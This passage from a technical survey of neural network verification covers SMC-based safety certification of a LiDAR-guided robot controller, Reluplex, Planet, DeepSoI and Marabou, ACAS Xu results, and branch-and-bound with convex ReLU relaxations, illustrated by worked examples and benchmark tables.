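| 38 | 2,418 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 23,347 | 8 |
| 218 | 76,337 | 37 |
| 298 | 142,487 | 87 |

Real scanners provide about 270 readings, so the partition itself is not a bottleneck. The figures Sun and colleagues report show the number of regions growing roughly quadratically with the number of beams, although they write that it grows exponentially with the number of beams and corners. Increasing the beams from 120 to 298, a factor of 2.5, multiplies the regions by 6.1. This is expected, because M segments can cross in at most M(M − 1)/2 points. The 142,487 regions become a problem later, when the method has to consider pairs of them.

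### One step as an SMC formula

For two regions R and R', the method asks whether the robot can move from R to R' in one time step. The unknowns are the state x, the next state x', the LiDAR image d, the control input u, and for each ReLU an input t, an output h and a Boolean variable b for its phase. The formula requires

- the start: the position in x lies in R;
- the end: the position in x' lies in R';
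- the physics: x' = Ax + Bu;
- the sensor: for each beam k, d_k = P_k p + Q_k, where p is the position in x and the constants P_k and Q_k belong to R;
- the network's weights: each layer's t is an affine function of the previous layer's h (of d in the first layer), and u is an affine function of the last layer's h;
- for each ReLU: if b, then h = t and t ≥ 0; if not b, then h = 0 and t < 0.

Everything above the last line is a linear constraint that always applies. The last line gives each ReLU two implications, and neither negates a convex constraint, so this is a monotone SMC formula. A solution is a state in R from which the network steers the robot into R'. If there is no solution, the robot cannot make the move from R to R'.

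### From single steps to a safe set

The regions cover only position, but a robot's state usually also includes speeds. Sun and colleagues divide each remaining coordinate into intervals of length ε. An abstract state consists of one region and one interval for each remaining coordinate, and the formula above then also specifies which intervals x and x' lie in. The finite abstraction is a graph whose nodes are the abstract states. An arrow from s to s' means the robot may be able to get from s to s' in one step.

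The algorithm starts with arrows between all abstract states and removes an arrow only when the SMC solver finds that the formula for that pair has no solution. Every real move therefore keeps its arrow, though some arrows may correspond to no real move. If a check runs out of time, its arrow stays, so the result is still sound. A rounding error that made a possible move look impossible would break soundness, because the algorithm would remove an arrow for a real move.

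To save work, the algorithm also builds a coarser partition from a few of the beams. It first checks whether the robot can get from s to any part of a coarse region. If the robot can't, the algorithm removes the arrows from s to all the small regions inside it. Otherwise, it checks those small regions one by one.

The safe set then follows by working backwards through the graph:

1. Mark every abstract state that contains a point of an obstacle or of the outer wall.
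2. Mark every abstract state that has an arrow to a marked one.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The graph is finite, so the marking reaches a fixed point. No arrow then leads from an unmarked state to a marked one, because step 2 would have marked the state it starts from. A robot that starts in the unmarked part therefore stays there at every later step, which makes the unmarked part an invariant set. This guarantee has no time limit, even though each formula covers a single step.

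The guarantee has two gaps. It covers the robot's position only at the time steps, so a fast robot that passes through a thin obstacle between two steps counts as safe. The proof also assumes that the next state always lies within the bounded state space. A step that leaves this space matches no abstract state and produces no arrow, so catching it would require adding an "outside" state and marking it as unsafe.

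Sun and colleagues state that the algorithm may not find the largest safe set. In the running example, suppose that the unsafe states are those from 0.9 to 1, instead of those from 1.5 up. The robot reaches them only if it starts between 0.9 and 1.1 or between 2.9 and 3, so starting states with a total length of 2.7 out of 3 are safe. With three cells of length 1, the algorithm certifies none of them, because the cell from 0 to 1 contains unsafe states and the other two cells have arrows to it. With thirty cells of length 0.1, it certifies cells with a total length of 2.6.

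The coarse regions can lose more safe area. In the algorithm as printed, the checks skip targets inside the robot's own coarse region, so the arrows to those targets always stay. One unsafe region then makes every other region in the same coarse region count as unsafe. Using fewer beams for the coarse partition reduces the number of checks but loses safe area.

### A formula with no clauses among the neurons

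In the sensor problem of the previous section, the formula included a clause limiting the number of attacked sensors to at most k, which constrained the SAT solver's choices from the start. The formula for a neural network has no such clause. Each b appears only in its own two implications, and nothing links one neuron's b to another's. All 2^M patterns therefore satisfy the Boolean abstraction, and the SAT solver's first proposal is arbitrary. The weights, the sensor and the physics affect later proposals only through the clauses that come from failed convex programs.

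SATEX, the prototype SMC solver, had its largest lead over CPLEX on artificial problems with thousands of Boolean clauses and no conflicts between convex constraints. A network check has comparatively few clauses and many such conflicts. It is also hardest when the robot cannot reach the region being checked, because SMC must then rule out every activation pattern. Most checks have this result, since a robot can reach only a few regions in one step.

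The formula also lacks constraints that hold in both phases, such as h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t. Without them, the formula allows a neuron to output any number when its phase is not fixed. A conflict that involves a single second-layer neuron must therefore include the phase of every first-layer neuron that feeds it. With 40 neurons in the first layer, such a clause has 41 entries and excludes one pattern in 2^41, or about one in two trillion.

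### Collecting the impossible patterns once

To remedy this, Sun and colleagues analyze each region before checking any moves. Pre-processing drops the physics and the target from the formula and keeps the starting region, the sensor and the network. This smaller formula is used to find which activation patterns can occur while the robot is in R. The SMC solver runs on it repeatedly, recording an irreducible infeasible set for each impossible pattern it proposes, until it has no patterns left to propose.

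The solver must also block each possible pattern it finds so that it can find others. The algorithm must not record these blocking clauses, because a later check that used them would miss real behaviour. The recorded conflicts hold for every target, so the algorithm adds them to all later checks that start in R. In the running example, the only recorded conflict clause is "a, or not b".

The results below are for one region and a range of networks. Sun and colleagues include two output neurons, which have no phase, in their totals. For instance, the network they describe as two layers of 40 is listed with 82 neurons. They call the recorded conflicts "counterexamples".

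| Hidden layers × ReLUs in each | Neurons in total | Possible patterns | Recorded conflicts | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 30 | 32 | 11 | 60 | 3 |
| 1 × 100 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 |
| 1 × 200 | 202 | 191 | 897 | 227 |
| 1 × 700 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 8,813 |
| 2 × 30 | 62 | 35 | 1,692 | 53 |
| 2 × 50 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 |
| 2 × 90 | 182 | 152 | 44,773 | 12,533 |
| 3 × 10 | 32 | 5 | 319 | 6 |
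| 3 × 15 | 47 | 7 | 5,506 | 149 |
| 3 × 20 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 12,620 |
| 4 × 10 | 42 | 5 | 1,328 | 90 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize the first row, where only 11 of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) patterns remain, and conclude that pre-processing is very effective at reducing the search. Their total includes the two outputs; without them, it is 2^30, or about 1.1 billion.

The small number of patterns comes more from the problem than from the solver. Within one region, all of the network's inputs depend only on the two coordinates of the robot's position, so each first-layer neuron changes phase along a straight line on the floor. M lines cut a plane into at most 1 + M + M(M − 1)/2 pieces, and each piece has one pattern. For 30 neurons the limit is 466, and fewer pieces lie within the region because many of the lines miss it. The proof that verification is NP-hard needs a separate input for each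 variable of the 3-SAT problem, but this network's inputs all depend on the same two coordinates. A network that also read the robot's speed, or the positions of other robots, could have far more patterns.

The number of possible patterns also varies with the region. For two layers of 40 neurons, Sun and colleagues tried eight regions and found 3 to 55 patterns in each, taking 54 to 216 seconds per region. Larger regions tended to have more patterns.

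### Depth costs more than width

One layer of 100 neurons and two layers of 50 have the same number of ReLUs and a similar number of possible patterns, 68 and 58. On the deeper network, the solver encountered 15 times as many conflicts and took nearly seven times as long. A third layer increases the time much more. Two layers of 30 took 53 seconds, while three layers of 20 took three and a half hours, and the solver went through 72,051 conflicts to find 45 possible patterns.

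The time also grew faster in networks with more layers. With one layer, going from 100 to 700 neurons multiplied the time by about 200, which is between the square and the cube of the sevenfold increase in size. With two layers, each extra ten neurons per layer multiplied the time by about two to three, starting from 30 neurons per layer. With three layers, adding five neurons per layer multiplied the time by 26, and adding another five multiplied it by 85.

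Sun and colleagues explain this by the fact that conflicts among neurons in early layers exclude more than conflicts in later ones. Geometry makes this precise for the first layer, where each phase restricts the position to one side of a line. By Helly's theorem, if a set of such half-planes has no common point within the region, then some three or fewer of them already have none. An irreducible conflict in the first layer therefore involves at most three neurons, no matter how wide the layer is.

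The position of a second-layer neuron's dividing line depends on the phases of the first-layer neurons. A clause about that line usually applies to only one pattern of first-layer phases, so the solver has to learn a similar clause for the next pattern. A few dozen first-layer patterns, with 50 second-layer neurons to settle under each, easily produce thousands of clauses. A third layer multiplies the number again. The ACAS Xu networks also have several layers, so this growth is a problem for them too.

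### Checking moves with and without pre-processing

Sun and colleagues then timed checks of moves between regions, with a one-hour limit. The last column below repeats the pre-processing times from their earlier experiment, where available.

| Hidden layers × ReLUs in each | Check with recorded conflicts (s) | Check without them (s) | Pre-processing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 80 | 0.5 | 50 | – |
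| 1 × 100 | 7 | over 3,600 | 43 |
| 2 × 10 | 0.1 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 2 × 20 | 5 | over 3,600 | 11 |
| 2 × 40 | 2.6 | over 3,600 | 108 |
| 2 × 70 | 0.8 | over 3,600 | 2,098 |
| 2 × 90 | 194 | over 3,600 | 12,533 |
| 3 × 10 | 0.4 | 389 | 6 |
| 3 × 20 | 59 | over 3,600 | 12,620 |

Without the recorded conflicts, the basic SMC loop finished for only 3 of the 17 networks tested, the largest of which had 80 ReLUs. It did not finish within an hour even on a network with two layers of 20 neurons.

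Sun and colleagues say pre-processing speeds up the check by two to three orders of magnitude. The times in the first column cannot include pre-processing, because for two layers of 90 the pre-processing took 12,533 seconds and the check took 194. For the smaller networks, pre-processing is worthwhile even for a single check. With two layers of 20, the two steps together take about 16 seconds, compared with more than an hour for a check without the recorded conflicts. For two layers of 90 and for three layers of 20, pre-processing takes about three and a half hours, which is longer than the limit for a plain check, so it is worthwhile only if the recorded conflicts are reused for many targets.

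Surprisingly, listing all the patterns is faster than answering one question about them, probably because of which conflicts the solver returns. When the formula includes a target, an impossible pattern often contains two or three phases that contradict each other, and the whole pattern also misses the target. An irreducible infeasible set can come from either conflict, as with the sets of two and five constraints in the running example. If the solver returns the longer set, the resulting clause excludes only one pattern. With the target removed, only contradictions among the phases remain, and the clauses are as general as they can be. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

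They also observe that, with the recorded conflicts, the time depends less on the network's architecture. The evidence for this is weak. The times for two-layer networks are 11 seconds at 50 neurons per layer, 0.8 seconds at 70 and 194 seconds at 90, which suggests the choice of regions matters a lot.

Pre-processing also leaves little for the SAT solver to do. Once the clauses exclude every impossible pattern, a check needs at most one convex program for each remaining pattern, or 33 for two layers of 40 neurons in the region used for timing. A plain list of the patterns would work as well as the solver. Each pattern also makes the robot's motion affine on its piece of the region, so one could calculate where that piece lands instead of testing targets one by one.

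### What a complete run would take

Sun and colleagues report times for the three stages separately, but no run of the whole algorithm. They don't give a safe set or say what share of the floor they could certify. For the network experiments, they omit the matrices A and B, the number of beams and how they trained the controllers. They also don't compare SMC with another verifier on these problems, although Reluplex and mixed-integer encodings of ReLU networks already existed. They argue against mixed-integer programming by citing the earlier SMC experiments, none of which contained a neural network, and the numerical trouble that a large M can cause.

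The paper doesn't state whether each time in its last table is for one pair of regions, but assuming it is, we can roughly estimate the total running time. The smallest partition reported, from 8 corners and 8 beams, has 111 regions and therefore about 12,300 ordered pairs. For a controller with two layers of 40 neurons, at 2.6 seconds per pair, the checks would take about nine hours. Pre-processing, at an average of 124 seconds per region, would add about four hours, so an engineer could run the whole process overnight.

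With 142,487 regions there are about 20 billion ordered pairs, and checking them at the same speed would take about 1,700 years. Checking coarse regions first would take much less time. If 8 of the beams gave a coarse partition of 137 regions, the algorithm would need at least 19 million checks, or about 19 months, plus roughly a thousand more checks for every coarse region that a first check could not exclude. Pre-processing alone would take nearly seven months. Small regions probably have fewer patterns, which would make their checks faster. The checks are also independent, so many computers could share the work.

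Including velocity in the state increases the number of checks further. Ten intervals for each of two velocity components multiply the number of abstract states by 100 and the number of pairs by 10,000. Sun and colleagues write that the number of times they must analyse the network is exponential in the number of regions, but for an algorithm that checks pairs, it is closer to the square of the number of regions. The number of abstract states does grow exponentially with the number of coordinates beyond position. SMC was meant to avoid dividing the state space into such cells, but the method needs them here because one formula covers only one step and the proof has to cover every step.

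### Later work on the same idea

In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Khedr (2021) kept the group's LiDAR partition and finite graph but changed the solver to PEREGRiNN, a verifier based on convex relaxations, and counted the safe and unsafe regions for ten networks. Khedr points out that most network verifiers accept one constraint on the inputs and a separate one on the outputs. Checking a move requires a constraint that links the two, because x' = Ax + Bu depends on both the state x that the network responds to and the control input u that it produces.

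A graph in Shoukry's slides on the project plots the share of safe regions as a robot's network trains for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), on an axis from 12 to 20 per cent. If these figures come from the same kind of abstraction, most of the floor remained uncertified, and the graph does not distinguish regions where the robot would crash from those that could not be certified because the cells were too coarse.

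*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) extends the approach to aircraft that land by camera. It replaces the LiDAR partition with a geometric model of the camera and divides the state space into small boxes. To build the graph, it runs the network once at the centre of each box and draws an arrow to the box where the aircraft ends up. This takes one evaluation per box, whereas the LiDAR method needs a solver call for each pair of regions. The result at the centre doesn't guarantee what happens at other points in the box, so the framework also relies on queries to neural network verifiers.

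Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), a separate group, verified a network that uses LiDAR to steer a small racing car. In *Case Study*, they report that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour in settings similar to the one they had modelled. They also describe patterns of LiDAR faults, which Sun and colleagues' proof leaves out because it assumes a noise-free sensor.

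## SMT solvers built around the network

In SMC, the SAT solver gets information about a network's weights only from failed convex programs. Two solvers published in 2017 use that information earlier. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, whose theory solver handles the ReLU itself as a constraint. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presented Planet, which still uses a SAT solver to choose the phases but adds a linear approximation of every ReLU whose phase is not yet fixed. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now uses both ideas.

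### Why put the ReLU inside the theory

When each ReLU is given to a general SMT solver as a choice between two cases, its SAT solver may have to try all 2^M activation patterns. Katz and colleagues add a new kind of statement to the theory, ReLU(t, h), which is true exactly when a neuron's input t and output h satisfy h = max(0, t). A network and a linear property then become a list of constraints joined by "and", so the SAT solver has no choices to make.

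The argument for this is that a solver can leave most phases undecided. If the bounds on t show that it is always positive or always negative, the phase is already settled. Otherwise, the theory solver may still find values that satisfy the ReLU without considering its phases. It has to split only the remaining neurons into two cases, which is called lazy splitting. The drawback is that the theory solver must now handle non-convex constraints, which no fast method is guaranteed to solve.

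### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex works with equations that express some variables, called basic, in terms of the others, called non-basic. It keeps a value for every variable, along with a lower and an upper bound. The values always satisfy the equations but may violate the bounds. To repair a basic variable that is out of bounds, simplex swaps it with a non-basic variable whose bounds allow the needed change, then corrects the out-of-bounds value. This swap is called a pivot. If no such non-basic variable exists, the constraints conflict.

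Reluplex treats a ReLU in the same way as a bound, as something the current values may violate for a time:

1. Fix any variable that is out of bounds, using ordinary simplex steps.
2. If all bounds hold, look for a neuron whose values violate h = max(0, t). If there is none, the current values are a solution.
3. Repair the neuron by changing h to max(0, t), or by changing t to h. This may push other variables out of bounds, so return to step 1.
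4. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case with t ≥ 0 and another with t ≤ 0.

The limit of five is a setting that worked well in tests. Some limit is necessary, because two repairs can keep undoing each other.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with one input x and two neurons. The neurons have inputs t1 = x and t2 = −x and outputs h1 and h2, and the network's output is y = h1 + h2. The solver must determine whether y can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. All values start at 0. The solver raises y to 0.5, and with h2 still 0, the equation for y requires h1 = 0.5. But t1 is still 0, which violates the first neuron's constraint, so the solver sets t1 to 0.5. The other equations now give x = 0.5 and t2 = −0.5, which agrees with h2 = 0. The solver has found a solution without splitting either neuron, whereas SMC would have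 fixed both phases before doing any arithmetic.

When there is no solution, Reluplex usually has to split, but each split tightens the bounds on other neurons. Suppose it splits on h1 in the running example. If h1 is inactive, x is at most 1, so the input of h2 is at most −1 and h2 must be inactive too. Reluplex therefore never examines the impossible pattern that SMC had to generate and rule out. On the collision avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was enough to settle all the others.

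### The ACAS Xu experiments

ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was more than certified aircraft hardware could comfortably store. The prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers, whereas earlier verification tools had handled networks with about 20 hidden neurons.

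Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple problems about whether an output could reach a certain value. With four hours per problem, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. The output could reach the value in every problem, so the test gives little evidence of how well the solvers prove that a value is unreachable. The SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic, while Reluplex used faster rounded arithmetic that does not guarantee soundness.

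The main experiment did involve proofs. The table gives a selection, with total times over all the networks on which Reluplex reached the stated result.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours | Deepest nesting of splits (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and slow | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 | 47 |
| No "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (first version) | 42 | proved | 7.8 | 22 |
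| The same (second version) | 42 | proved | 3.5 | 21 |
| "Strong right" if an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | proved | 5.4 | 46 |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | timed out | – | – |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 | 69 |

The split depth stayed far below 300 levels, which supports the argument for lazy splitting. The first property still took about 1.5 million splits. The counterexample in the last row matched a fault that engineers had already seen in simulation.

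Running time depended heavily on the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues also tested whether one network gives the same advisory throughout a small box around a chosen input. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds with a box of half-width 0.01 and about four hours with a half-width of 0.1. Fewer neurons can change phase in a small region, as with the LiDAR robot.

ACAS Xu has remained a standard benchmark, and Marabou's developers still entered it in the 2024 competition, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). But its networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input space into small boxes and prove the property on each one separately. This is impractical for a network that reads camera images, so good results on ACAS Xu may not carry over to such networks.

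### Planet, the closest relative of SMC

Planet combines a SAT solver, MiniSat, with a linear programming solver. It also handles max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of several inputs and are common in image recognition. Unlike SMC, it places constraints on a ReLU even while its phase is open. If bounds show that the input t lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then Planet requires

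h ≥ 0, h ≥ t and h ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Every true behaviour of the network satisfies these inequalities for every ReLU, so if the linear program has no solution, the original problem has none either.

Planet shrinks the triangles before it searches. It adds the property being checked to the linear program, then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each neuron. The new bounds give smaller triangles, and Planet repeats the process until the gains become small.

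This is already enough for Planet to prove the running example safe before the SAT solver chooses any phase, whereas SMC needed four rounds. The input of h2 lies between −2 and 1, so its triangle gives h2 ≤ x/3. With h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ x − 1, the next state x' = x − 2h1 + 2h2 can be as high as 5/3, at x = 1, so the triangles do not immediately exclude the target of 1.5. But they allow x' to reach 1.5 only if x is between 0.9 and 1.5. In that range the input of h2 is negative, so h2 is 0 and x' = x − 2h1 is at most 1, which is below the target.

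If the triangles do not settle the question, the search begins:

1. The SAT solver fixes the phase of one neuron.
2. Planet passes the new bounds through the network. If they force other neurons into one phase, it tells the SAT solver. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, much less than a linear program.
3. When no further phases follow, Planet solves the linear program, with exact constraints for the fixed neurons and triangles for the open ones.
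4. If there is no solution, the SAT solver learns a conflict clause and backtracks. If there is one, it fixes another phase. Once all phases are fixed the linear program is exact, and a solution is a counterexample.

To shorten the clauses, Planet gives each fixed phase a slack variable and minimises the weighted sum of the slacks. It then forces the largest slack to zero and solves again, repeating this until the program becomes infeasible. The clause contains the phases whose slacks were forced to zero. SMC also ranks constraints by slack, but it computes the ranking only once.

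Planet also gets information from checks that succeed. Its objective is to minimize the outputs of the open ReLUs. If any output is still above zero, at least one of the open ReLUs must be active, and the SAT solver can learn this as a clause.

SMC checks only complete assignments, whereas Planet can reject an assignment with just three of 300 phases fixed, and the resulting clause excludes at least an eighth of all phase patterns. Running the checks earlier would not by itself give SMC the same benefit. The LiDAR formula puts no limits on neurons whose phases are not yet fixed, so a partial assignment would rarely conflict with anything unless constraints like Planet's triangles were added.

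Ehlers's experiments suggest that the triangle relaxation matters more than the SAT search. The first test had 500 questions about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Gurobi and Yices were impractically slow on these questions. When Ehlers added Planet's linear constraints to their input, both became much faster, and Gurobi beat Planet on most questions. Part of Gurobi's advantage comes from its highly tuned code, since Planet used a slower, free linear programming solver. But the result weakens the case for using a SAT solver here, because Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, did as well with the same relaxation.

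The second test used a digit recogniser with 1,341 nodes, most of them linear. Planet proved in under two minutes that changing the pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8 per cent could not make the network read it as a 4. When changes of up to 12 per cent were allowed, Planet ran out of time after four hours. Ehlers noticed that Planet learned long conflict clauses in this harder case, a problem SMC also had on networks with several layers.

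*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but criticizes Planet for lacking a heuristic to choose which neuron to split. Strictly speaking, Planet leaves this choice to MiniSat's general-purpose heuristic, which does not use the network's weights or bounds.

### Searching over phases with a cost function

A Reluplex repair may violate the linear constraints, and the simplex steps that follow may undo the repair. The solver can repeat this cycle until it splits. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, replaced the repairs with a cost function that measures how far the current values are from satisfying all the ReLUs. They implemented it in Marabou.

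The error of one neuron is min(h − t, h). The first term is zero when h = t, as it should be for an active neuron, and the second is zero when h = 0, as it should be for an inactive one. Inside Planet's triangle neither term can be negative, so the error is zero exactly when h = max(0, t). The sum of infeasibilities is the total error over all neurons. If it reaches zero, the current values are a genuine counterexample.

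A convex solver can't minimise this sum directly because of the min in each term. If one picks a phase for each neuron, however, and keeps only the matching term, the sum becomes linear. The search procedure, DeepSoI, works as follows:

1. Solve the relaxed problem, and pick the phases that best fit the solution.
2. Minimise the linear cost for those phases. If the minimum is zero, stop with a counterexample.
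3. Flip the phase of one randomly chosen neuron and minimise again. Keep the flip if the cost falls. If it rises, keep the flip with a probability that shrinks as the rise grows, so that the search can escape from local minima.
4. After a set number of rejected flips (two in the experiments), give up and split on a neuron, preferring those whose flips have changed the cost most.

With the target x' ≥ 1.5 in the running example, the minimum cost is 0.25 when both neurons are inactive or only h1 is active, 1 when both are active, and 1.25 when only h2 is active. None of these is zero, so there is no counterexample.

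SMC's sum of slacks adapts the same technique from convex optimisation. However, SMC allows violations of any constraint in the proposal, which can include the physics and the target, and uses the slacks to find a conflict clause. DeepSoI allows only the ReLUs to be violated and always enforces the weights, the property and the triangles. Its cost indicates which pattern to try next, but a positive cost rules out only the pattern being tested, and the solver doesn't learn a clause from it. Proofs of safety come from the surrounding case splits, when a relaxed problem has no solution.

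Wu and colleagues tested this on 990 questions about 11 networks, with an hour of processor time for each. The table shows how many of 90 questions each method solved on each of four of these networks. All three methods started from the same bounds.

| Network | ReLUs | Case splits with linear programs | The same with DeepSoI | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 512 | 47 | 70 | 77 |
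| Digits, 6 layers | 1,536 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Aircraft taxiing, 4 layers | 2,048 | 2 | 71 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 6 layers | 5,196 | 21 | 51 | 30 |

Over all 11 networks, the totals were 463, 730 and 673. DeepSoI accounts for most of the gain over plain case splitting, since it solved 711 even with the older rule for choosing splits. On the three digit-recognition networks, it solved 136 questions, while PEREGRiNN, the verifier that Khedr used in place of SMC, solved 121. PEREGRiNN also guides a convex solver with a cost function, but that function only approximates the ReLU errors, so reaching its minimum does not guarantee a real counterexample.

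The advantage may be smaller for proofs of safety. When Wu and colleagues compared two-thread versions of DeepSoI and ERAN, a competing verifier, most of the extra questions DeepSoI solved had counterexamples. The two performed similarly on questions without counterexamples. Most checks for the LiDAR robot have no counterexample.

### What Marabou accepts

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. By version 2.0, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), DeepSoI had replaced the Reluplex procedure as the default. Marabou also passes bounds through the network after every split and immediately uses the results in the search. On 745 questions from four applications, version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428, including 263 on which it was at least ten times as fast.

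The 2024 version supports twelve kinds of non-linear constraint:

| Constraint | Treatment |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value, sign, maximum, rounding, clipping, either-or between linear constraints | complete search by case splits |
| Sigmoid, tanh (smooth S-shaped activations) | relaxation, refined where it is too loose |
| Softmax, product of two variables | relaxation only |

Users can also add linear constraints between any variables, including those of hidden neurons. Marabou therefore avoids the restriction that Khedr noted in most verifiers, which accept only separate constraints on inputs and outputs. With almost no changes, an engineer could give it Sun and colleagues' formula for a move between two regions. However, the list does not include sine or cosine, which appear in the equations of any vehicle that turns.

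The same flexibility allows queries that span several time steps. Wu and colleagues describe how Amir and colleagues looked for infinite loops in a navigation robot's behaviour. They made k copies of the network, linked each copy to the next through the robot's motion, and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and some of these also occurred on the real robot. In other cases it proved that no such loop exists. Version 2.0 completed one of these proofs in about 14 minutes, while the early version had not finished after an hour. Each extra step adds another copy of every ReLU, so this approach suits small networks and short sequences.

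*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) uses Marabou on a controller for docking a spacecraft in two dimensions. The aim is to show that the spacecraft always eventually moves towards its target, although it may move away at first. For increasing values of k, the method uses Marabou to check whether this property can still fail after k steps. The paper configures Marabou to pass the search to a mixed-integer solver, so the answers do not come from Marabou's own case splitting.

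Marabou has also analysed networks that don't control physical machines, such as Decima, which schedules jobs on computer clusters. The analysis checked whether users could get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. For most of the job profiles tested, Marabou proved that they could not, and for some it found cases where they could.

### Newer versions and their limits

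The newest work on Marabou partly reverses the 2017 design choice. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) return control of the search to a SAT solver, with Boolean variables for the phases and Marabou as the theory solver. They argue that this separation lets a verifier benefit from progress in SAT solving, including conflict clauses and checkable proofs. As in Planet, the theory solver can reject a partial assignment and infer further phases. PICID currently supports only ReLU networks, a much narrower range of networks than Marabou supports.

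Speed on large networks remains the main weakness. In the 2023 competition, Marabou solved 594 questions, against 721 for α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on GPUs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is widest for larger networks, and in 2024 they listed GPU support as future work. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which tests a new rule for choosing splits, still describes Marabou as running on CPUs. The largest digit network in its Marabou tests has six layers of 256 neurons, or 1,536 ReLUs, as did the largest in the DeepSoI experiments four years earlier.

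## Branch and bound with convex relaxations

A branch-and-bound verifier computes a bound on the worst outcome over a whole group of cases, and splits the group only if the bound does not prove every case safe. Most of its computation goes into these bounds, and it needs very little logical reasoning.

The argument for this approach is that a SAT solver can infer little about a ReLU network, because only the weights connect the phases. Bounds extract some of that information directly. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input t. If they show that t never changes sign, the phase is fixed. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning either phase may occur, but tighter bounds still make its relaxation more accurate. Ehlers's experiments had already suggested that this approach was promising, since Gurobi beat Planet on most questions once it had Planet's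 linear constraints.

### From the mixed-integer encoding to the triangle

A mixed-integer program represents an unstable neuron with a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ u z, h ≤ t − l(1 − z), z = 0 or 1.

When z = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ t, so h equals t, and t cannot be negative. When z = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0, and t cannot be positive. The encoding is therefore exact. It is a big-M encoding with u and −l in place of M, so its efficiency depends on how tight the bounds are.

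Now let z take any value from 0 to 1. The third inequality requires z to be at least h/u, and the fourth requires it to be at most (t − l − h)/(−l). A suitable z exists only if the first of these numbers is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

h ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

This constraint, together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t, defines the triangle that Planet uses, so the triangle relaxation is the mixed-integer encoding without the requirement that z be an integer. The triangle's area is −lu/2, so halving both l and u quarters it.

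A verifier can use this relaxation, or any other that gives sound bounds, in the following loop:

1. Calculate a bound on the worst outcome for the current group of cases.
2. If the bound rules out an unsafe outcome, discard the group.
3. Otherwise, run the network on some inputs from the group. If one leads to an unsafe outcome, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, split the group and return to step 1 for each part.

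The split can fix the phase of one neuron or, when there are few inputs, cut the range of one input in half. Once every phase is fixed, the linear program is exact, so a verifier that splits on neurons will always reach an answer if it has enough time.

### The running example with one split

In the running example, the question is whether x' = x − 2h1 + 2h2 can reach 1.5 when x lies between 0 and 3, where h1 = max(0, x − 1) and h2 = max(0, x − 2).

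The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which treats every quantity as an independent range. Here h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so x' lies between −4 and 5. The triangles keep some of the connection between x and each neuron. As in the Planet calculation, they give h2 ≤ x/3 and limit x' to at most 5/3. This bound is much closer to the true maximum of 1, but it does not exclude 1.5.

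Suppose the verifier splits on neuron 1. If the neuron is inactive, x is at most 1. The input of neuron 2 is then at most −1, so h2 is 0 and x' = x, which is at most 1. If neuron 1 is active, x lies between 1 and 3 and x' = 2 − x + 2h2. The input of neuron 2 then lies between −1 and 1, which gives a smaller triangle whose upper edge is h2 ≤ (x − 1)/2. Substituting this bound gives x' ≤ 1 again, which completes the proof.

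The split works only because the verifier recalculates the bounds on neuron 2. With the old bound h2 ≤ x/3, both branches would still allow x' to reach 5/3. Splitting on neuron 2 would have worked even with the old bounds, which is one reason researchers put so much effort into choosing which neuron to split.

SMC needed four convex programs for this example, one for each pattern. Branch and bound needs three relaxed problems, the original and its two branches. It never checks the impossible pattern, and it uses one calculation to handle both patterns in which neuron 1 is active. The difference is small here, but on a network with 300 neurons, a branch that fixes 10 phases and passes the test settles 2^290 patterns at once.

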